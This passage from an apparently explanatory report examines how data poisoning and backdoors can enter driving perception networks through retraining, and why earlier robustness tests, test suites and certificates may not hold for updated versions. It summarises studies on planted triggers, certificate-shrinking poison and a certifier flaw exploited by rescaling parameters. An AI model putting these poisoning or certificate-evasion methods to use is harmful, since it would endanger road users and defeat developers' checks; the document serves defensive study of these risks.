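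The worked examples also concern accidental faults. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 with 9,500 annotated fails. Another rejects pedestrian examples with more than 70% of the person hidden. A dataset containing 200 correctly labelled clips of planted barrels could pass both tests.

Abbaspour and colleagues leave protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised changes to future research, and suggest access control, encryption and threat modelling. Their framework therefore covers records that would help after a poisoning attack, but not how to prevent or detect one. This is their interpretation of the standard, which may itself go further. Access control and encryption would make it harder for an intruder to edit files or labels. Of the three measures, only threat modelling could identify the risk of a planted object, and only if the analysts consider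 what people can do to the street.

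## What retraining does to earlier robustness evidence

Removing planted clips and retraining produces a network that nobody has tested. So does every ordinary update. Before releasing version n of a perception network, a developer collects robustness evidence, meaning test results or mathematical proofs that show how this particular network behaves under attack or disturbance. Version n+1 is a different function:

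fₙ₊₁ = Train(D ∪ C ∪ P, s)

D is the old training data, C is the new ordinary recordings, P is any recordings an attacker has influenced, and s is the random choices made during training. The developer holds C and P mixed together and doesn't know which recordings belong to P, or whether any do.

Robustness evidence from version n still applies to version n, and it matters for cars that haven't installed the update. To apply it to version n+1, the developer needs a reason to think that retraining preserved the tested property, even though an attacker may have chosen some of the training data to destroy it.

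### A backdoor introduced at an update

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) started with clean networks and poisoned them in a later phase of training. The networks process recordings from event cameras, which record when each pixel's brightness changes instead of taking a series of full pictures. The researchers divided each recording into 16 time steps. In their most successful attack on handwritten digits, they poisoned a recording by moving all its events into one step without changing their locations. Software that adds up each pixel's events over the whole recording therefore gets the same result as before.

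The digit network trained on clean data for five passes and then on poisoned data for another twelve. The attack altered only recordings of the digit zero, so every label stayed correct. With 59 altered recordings, less than 0.1% of the training set, the attack success rate was 100%. Even with 592 altered recordings, accuracy on clean recordings was 99%, the same as for a network trained only on clean data.

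That clean network never mistook another digit for a zero when the events came in a single burst. A developer who had tested it against this trigger would have correctly reported that it was safe, but that finding would no longer have applied after the update. The study also tests a clean network with the trigger and a poisoned one without it, two comparisons missing from the billboard and LiDAR experiments.

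The attack was easier to notice on harder data, such as event recordings of CIFAR-10 pictures, where clean accuracy fell from 62% to 54% for one type of network. Ordinary testing should catch a drop that large. The attacker edited timestamps in files, which a person on the street can't do, and none of the recordings came from driving.

### Why "the change was small" is weak evidence

The 59 recordings show that the amount of data added in an update is a poor guide to whether old test results still roughly hold, even when the update adds only 1%. Ordinary recordings push a network in many directions, so their effects partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose recordings that all push the same way.

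A small change in average accuracy doesn't show that earlier robustness results still hold, either. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) compared language models before and after updates that were supposed to affect only one subject. After a medical update, one model's accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers there had changed, about 4.4% from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. These changes largely cancelled out in the average even though nobody had poisoned the data, so a deliberate change could easily go unnoticed among them.

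The developer could instead point out that the network's parameters barely moved. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) examined guarantees of this kind for software that tells people what to change to get a different decision, such as raising their income to get a loan. One method guarantees that its advice stays valid if the model's parameters move only within a small interval. The advice also stayed valid in 98% to 99% of models that the researchers had retrained or redesigned. But the paper attributes this to how they retrained the models, and warns that retraining them differently could invalidate much of the advice without contradicting the guarantee. Retraining on poisoned data could have this effect.

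One version of the argument works if there is a limit on how far the update moved the model's scores. Suppose version n gives a sign a score of 5 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit". If the update moved neither score by more than 1, the gap of 3 can shrink by at most 2, and the answer is still "stop". Usama and Qadir prove that if no score moves by more than δ, an answer can change only if its lead was at most 2δ. This requires δ to hold for the image in question. A developer can measure how far the scores moved on test images, but a backdoor may leave those scores almost unchanged and greatly change the scores for images that contain the trigger.

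### Attack tests

In an attack test, the developer searches for a small change to an image that makes the network fail. The search adapts to the network under test, so the developer has to repeat it on version n+1. Reusing the altered images from the previous test is a much weaker check, because the developer altered them to make the old network fail.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, measured the effects of model updates image by image. They took seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all designed to resist attack, and treated replacing one with another as an update. For each classifier, they ran a new search for attacks on 2,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

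Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, the update made roughly 2% to 6% of the images newly vulnerable. In one case, the share of images misclassified under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. This was a net improvement of 18 images, as 144 became safe and 126 became vulnerable.

Retraining can make a classifier more accurate on ordinary images but reduce its accuracy under attack by much more, and tests on ordinary images alone won't reveal that loss. The researchers fine-tuned one classifier with a method that encourages it to keep the previous classifier's correct answers on ordinary images. Its error on ordinary images fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, while its error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%.

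Angioni and colleagues' own method also trains on altered images and penalises lost robustness. It avoided the collapse, but it reduced the share of newly vulnerable images by only 0.18 percentage points on average compared with installing the new classifier alone. These experiments involved no poisoning. The classifiers also differed in design and training method, so successive versions from one carmaker might differ less.

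Repeating the search still leaves a backdoor's trigger largely untested, because a search that changes each pixel by 3% won't produce a yellow square on a stop sign. The developer can add tests with stickers, cones and mud, but these cover only the objects that somebody thought to include, and an attacker can read the same studies and choose something else.

### Test suites and rare triggers

A statistical test suite runs the network on a sample of recorded scenes and counts failures. After an update, the developer has to rerun every scene and compare the results scene by scene. In one of Angioni and colleagues' updates, ordinary error barely changed, from 12.97% to 12.89%, but 4.09% of the images went from correctly classified to misclassified.

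Suppose version n+1 handles 3,000 trigger-free scenes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1% if the scenes are a random sample of the traffic in question and nobody used them in training.

Suppose that a trigger appears in one scene per million and the network fails every time it appears. A random sample of 3,000 scenes would contain 0.003 trigger scenes on average. The backdoor adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the test's conclusion is correct even though the backdoor always works.

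| Scenes tested without failure | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that the sample includes the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

A fleet drives through far more scenes than any of these suites contains. If one scene in a million contained the trigger, a million cars that each pass 100 scenes a day would meet it about 100 times a day. The bound on that rate applies only to traffic like the sample, and an attacker can raise the rate after the update is released by putting the trigger beside a busy junction.

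Reusing the same 3,000 scenes to test every version is also a problem. If version n fails on 12 of them and the developer trains the next version on those 12, it may pass them without improving on other similar scenes. The 0.1% bound then no longer holds, because the developer used the test scenes to shape the network. Usama and Qadir similarly require a correction when developers reuse test data that have already influenced which version they released.

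### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that a network gives the same answer for every change to an image up to a stated size. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to make such proofs easier, defines the underlying robustness property through a computation on the deployed model. A retrained network therefore needs a new computation, or a proof that connects it to the old network.

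Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise of strength σ to each, and takes the network's most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, it can't change within a distance of

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At σ = 0.25, a probability of 99% gives a radius of 0.58, and 60% gives 0.06.

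Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed poison to shrink this radius. They changed each pixel in CIFAR-10's training images of ships by at most 0.03 and kept the label "ship". They chose the changes by solving two nested optimization problems. The inner one trained a network on the poisoned images, and the outer one adjusted those images to minimize the certified radius for ships.

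They then trained new networks from scratch with three methods intended to improve robustness. The table gives averages over five training runs at σ = 0.25, measured on 500 clean test images of ships. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classified correctly with a radius above zero.

| Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
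|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.521 | 0.059 | 86% | 27% |
| MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 84% | 72% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 79% | 56% |

Mehra and colleagues claim a reduction of more than 30%, but in four of their 15 main settings, all with handwritten digits, the reduction was 25% to 27%. The poison still worked when the developer used a different robust training method or a deeper network than the attacker expected.

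Robust training did defeat an older kind of poison, which was designed to lower accuracy under ordinary training. After training on the poisoned data, ordinary networks classified fewer than 1% of ships correctly, but networks trained with Gaussian noise classified 88% correctly. A developer who had tested only the older attack might wrongly conclude that robust training also protects against poisoning.

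A developer who recomputes the certificates after the new attack will see the damage, because the proofs for the poisoned network are valid and cover a smaller radius. In the worst case, certified accuracy fell so far that an ordinary test would probably have revealed the problem too. The danger is that a developer will quote version n's radius for version n+1. The attack also seems to have edited every training image of the chosen class, a tenth of CIFAR-10, which is far more of the data than someone could affect by changing a few streets.

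### Reading a new certificate

A lower certified score doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on the same handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of test images that they could certify at one size of disturbance averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

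Le and Cao tested each network on only 100 images and used none of Mehra and colleagues' robust training methods. The radius Mehra and colleagues reported for clean ships varied much less between runs, by about 0.05 around an average of 0.521, so robust training may make certificates more repeatable. But the two studies measured different things, and a developer would still need several training runs to distinguish the effect of new data from chance.

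An excellent certified score doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Suppose the trigger is a square of 3 by 3 pixels, and it changes each of the three colour values in those pixels by 0.5. Its distance from the original image is

√(27 × 0.5²) ≈ 2.6,

about five times the average radius in the Gaussian noise experiment. The network could have a valid certificate around every ordinary stop sign and still misread a stop sign with the square on it.

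Certifying the image with the square wouldn't necessarily help. As *Lipschitz Thinking* points out, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A poisoned network might classify the image as "speed limit" so consistently that the wrong prediction gets a large certified radius.

### Reusing proofs from the previous version

Computing certificates is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse them. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, do this by measuring how often the old and new networks disagree. If they give different answers on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies of an image, the new network has a radius of at least

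r_new = σ Φ⁻¹(p − ζ),

as long as p − ζ is above one half. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the old radius is 0.32. A disagreement rate of 1% reduces it only to 0.31, but a rate of 30% reduces it to 0.06.

Ugare and colleagues tested this on networks that they had compressed to run faster. When they stored the parameters with less precision, the disagreement bound averaged about 1%, and reusing the old results made certification up to 4.1 times faster. They didn't test networks retrained on new data, which might disagree more with the original. The developer still has to run the new network on noisy copies of each test image, so the method makes new evidence faster to produce but doesn't replace it.

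Another approach is to prove that outputs stay safe for a whole set of inputs. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) considers driving networks that engineers keep fine-tuning, which can invalidate an earlier proof. Its method stores the range of values that the old proof established after each layer. If each layer of the new network maps one stored range into the next, and the final layer maps the last stored range into the safe outputs, the proof also holds for the new network. In tests on a one-tenth-scale vehicle, reusing parts of the old proof took as little as 0.16% of the original verification time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reports average speedups of 2.4 to 3.8 times with another method of reusing proofs.

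These checks examine the new parameters, so they are much better than assuming that the old proof still holds. If poisoning pushed a layer outside its stored range, the check would fail and the developer would need a new proof. But the result covers only the inputs that the developer specified. The inputs that trigger a backdoor could lie outside that set, and nobody has a mathematical description of every street where a trigger, such as an odd pair of barrels, might appear.

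Another kind of certificate directly limits the effect of poisoned training data. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies defences that use random selections of the data. A simple related method splits the training set into separate parts, trains a network on each and combines their predictions by vote. Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and which part a clip goes into doesn't depend on the other clips. Then 200 planted clips can affect at most 200 networks, so they can't overturn a lead of more than 400 votes.

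Splitting 50,000 clips into about 1,000 parts would give each network only about 50 clips, far too few to learn to drive from. Using 100 parts would give each network 500 clips, but 200 planted clips spread over those parts could affect all 100 networks. The developer also has to guess how many clips an attacker could plant. Still, this guarantee addresses poisoning itself, unlike a radius around a test image.

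### Test data from the same fleet

Abbaspour and colleagues note that developers usually split a dataset into training and test subsets. If an attacker has planted objects in the streets where the fleet records, both subsets can contain clips of them. Suppose 200 clips show barrels that the attacker planted at left-hand bends, and the developer randomly assigns 80% of all clips to the training set and the rest to the test set. About 160 of those 200 clips will end up in the training set and 40 in the test set.

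A network that relies on the barrels does well on those 40 clips, so a poisoned network can even outscore a clean one on the contaminated test set. If two candidates perform equally well on all the other clips, but one uses the barrels to find faint lane lines at bends, that one scores higher and the developer releases it.

Like testing on held-out traffic lights, separating clips by date or street won't reveal the poisoning if the attacker has used the same arrangement across the whole region for months. Recomputing robustness certificates on contaminated images can miss it too, since the network may be very stable in scenes where the barrels match the bend.

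### When the previous version is already poisoned

Comparing a new version with the old one reveals a backdoor only if the two behave differently. If version n learned the false association with barrels and version n+1 inherited it, both will report a bend on the same straight road, and the comparison will show no difference.

If the developer also saves version n's outputs as the correct answers for later tests, a clean version n+1 that recognises the straight road will appear to have introduced an error.

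Training methods that discourage unwanted changes can also preserve a backdoor. Usama and Qadir reduced side effects by training the updated model to reproduce the old model's decisions on unlabelled inputs. If those inputs included the trigger, the new model would learn the backdoor too. Angioni and colleagues' method copies the old model only where it resisted attack and gave the labelled answer. This is safer, but it could still reinforce a shortcut on correctly labelled images of barrels at bends. Neither team tested its method with a poisoned old model.

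Starting the next round of training from poisoned parameters carries a similar risk, since Gu and colleagues' stop-sign backdoor partly survived retraining. Someone who can edit the starting parameters can also interfere with certification. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a flaw in one certification program that made it wrongly report networks as robust. The attack repeatedly halves the parameters in one layer and doubles those in the next, which barely changes the network's behaviour but eventually causes errors in the program's arithmetic. The flaw could persist even after robust training from those parameters. An attacker who can only change a street cannot set parameters this way, and a certifier with verified arithmetic blocks the attack.

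A gradual change can go unnoticed even if the first version was clean. Suppose each update moves the predicted lane line near barrels by 3 centimetres, and the developer investigates only shifts above 5 centimetres. Every comparison with the previous version passes, but after ten updates the line has moved 30 centimetres. The developer should also compare each version with a fixed older one, preferably from before the company began using customer recordings.

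### What can carry over

The requirement that the car must recognise a stop sign from 50 metres away, with or without a sticker, still applies after retraining. The developer can also reuse an attack test's instructions, software and pass criteria, but has to run the test again on the retrained network to get a new result.

Earlier evidence about parts of the car that retraining didn't change can still apply. Suppose a radar check with fixed rules stops the car from driving into a large object that the camera network has missed. If neither the radar nor the rules changed, the old tests of that check remain relevant. The developer still has to test the connection between the check and the retrained network, because the network may send its outputs at different times or with different confidence scores.

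This protection is weaker if the second check is also a trained network. A LiDAR detector retrained on the same planted recordings could have learned the same association as the camera network. Even a fully independent sensor can check only what it can measure, so radar may detect a stationary lorry but can't read a speed limit sign.

### Tests to add before an update

A separate test set, recorded by the developer's own cars on routes that outsiders can't predict, reduces the risk of contamination. The developer should choose the roads without using the fleet's upload rule, since an attacker may have placed objects to trigger that rule. Planted objects would then appear in the test set only if one of the developer's cars happened to pass them.

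A clean test set rarely contains the trigger, so the developer also needs staged scenes. On a closed road, staff can put barrels, balloons and unusual signs beside both straight lanes and bends, and check whether the predicted line moves. These scenes test combinations that might appear only once in several million ordinary scenes, but they can't support a claim about the overall failure rate because they aren't a random sample of traffic.

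Comparing versions on unlabelled recordings can help direct human review. Usama and Qadir ask the developer to declare, before training, where an update is meant to change decisions, and to count every other change as a side effect. For a driving network, the declared area might be tram signals in one city. They say the EU AI Act exempts learning-driven changes from reassessment if the original conformity assessment already specified them.

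For some updated language models, a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled examples were enough to certify that at most 5% of decisions had changed outside the declared area. Those decisions were multiple-choice answers, not lane lines or object boxes. Changes caused by a trigger that appears once per million scenes would also fall far below a 5% limit. For detecting poisoning, the list of changed decisions may be more useful than the rate, because reviewers can check whether the same object appears in several of the scenes involved.

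Retraining without suspect clips can help a developer trace a known fault. The developer can run the same comparison before an update by leaving out all the new customer recordings. Le and Cao's results suggest training several networks with the recordings and several without, using different seeds. If all five networks trained with the recordings have the fault and none of the five trained without them do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

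These networks will also disagree on ordinary scenes for good reasons, because the new recordings should improve performance on rare roads and weather. They may also agree on every planted clip, since the painted line gives the same answer as the barrels. The developer could make the comparison more revealing by cutting out objects that are common in the new recordings but rare in the old ones, and pasting them into scenes where they don't belong. With 1,000 such objects and 100 scenes for each, the developer would run 100,000 edited images through both groups of networks and review the objects that repeatedly affect only one group. Unlike masking a scene to test a suspected cue, this method doesn't require anyone to suspect the object in advance, but no one has yet tested it against a planted object.

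Leaving out only the latest recordings won't expose a backdoor that entered the data two years ago. The developer could leave out older periods or whole regions in turn, but each omission would require a full set of training runs. It would take fewer runs to do this only for major releases and compare smaller updates with the last version that passed.
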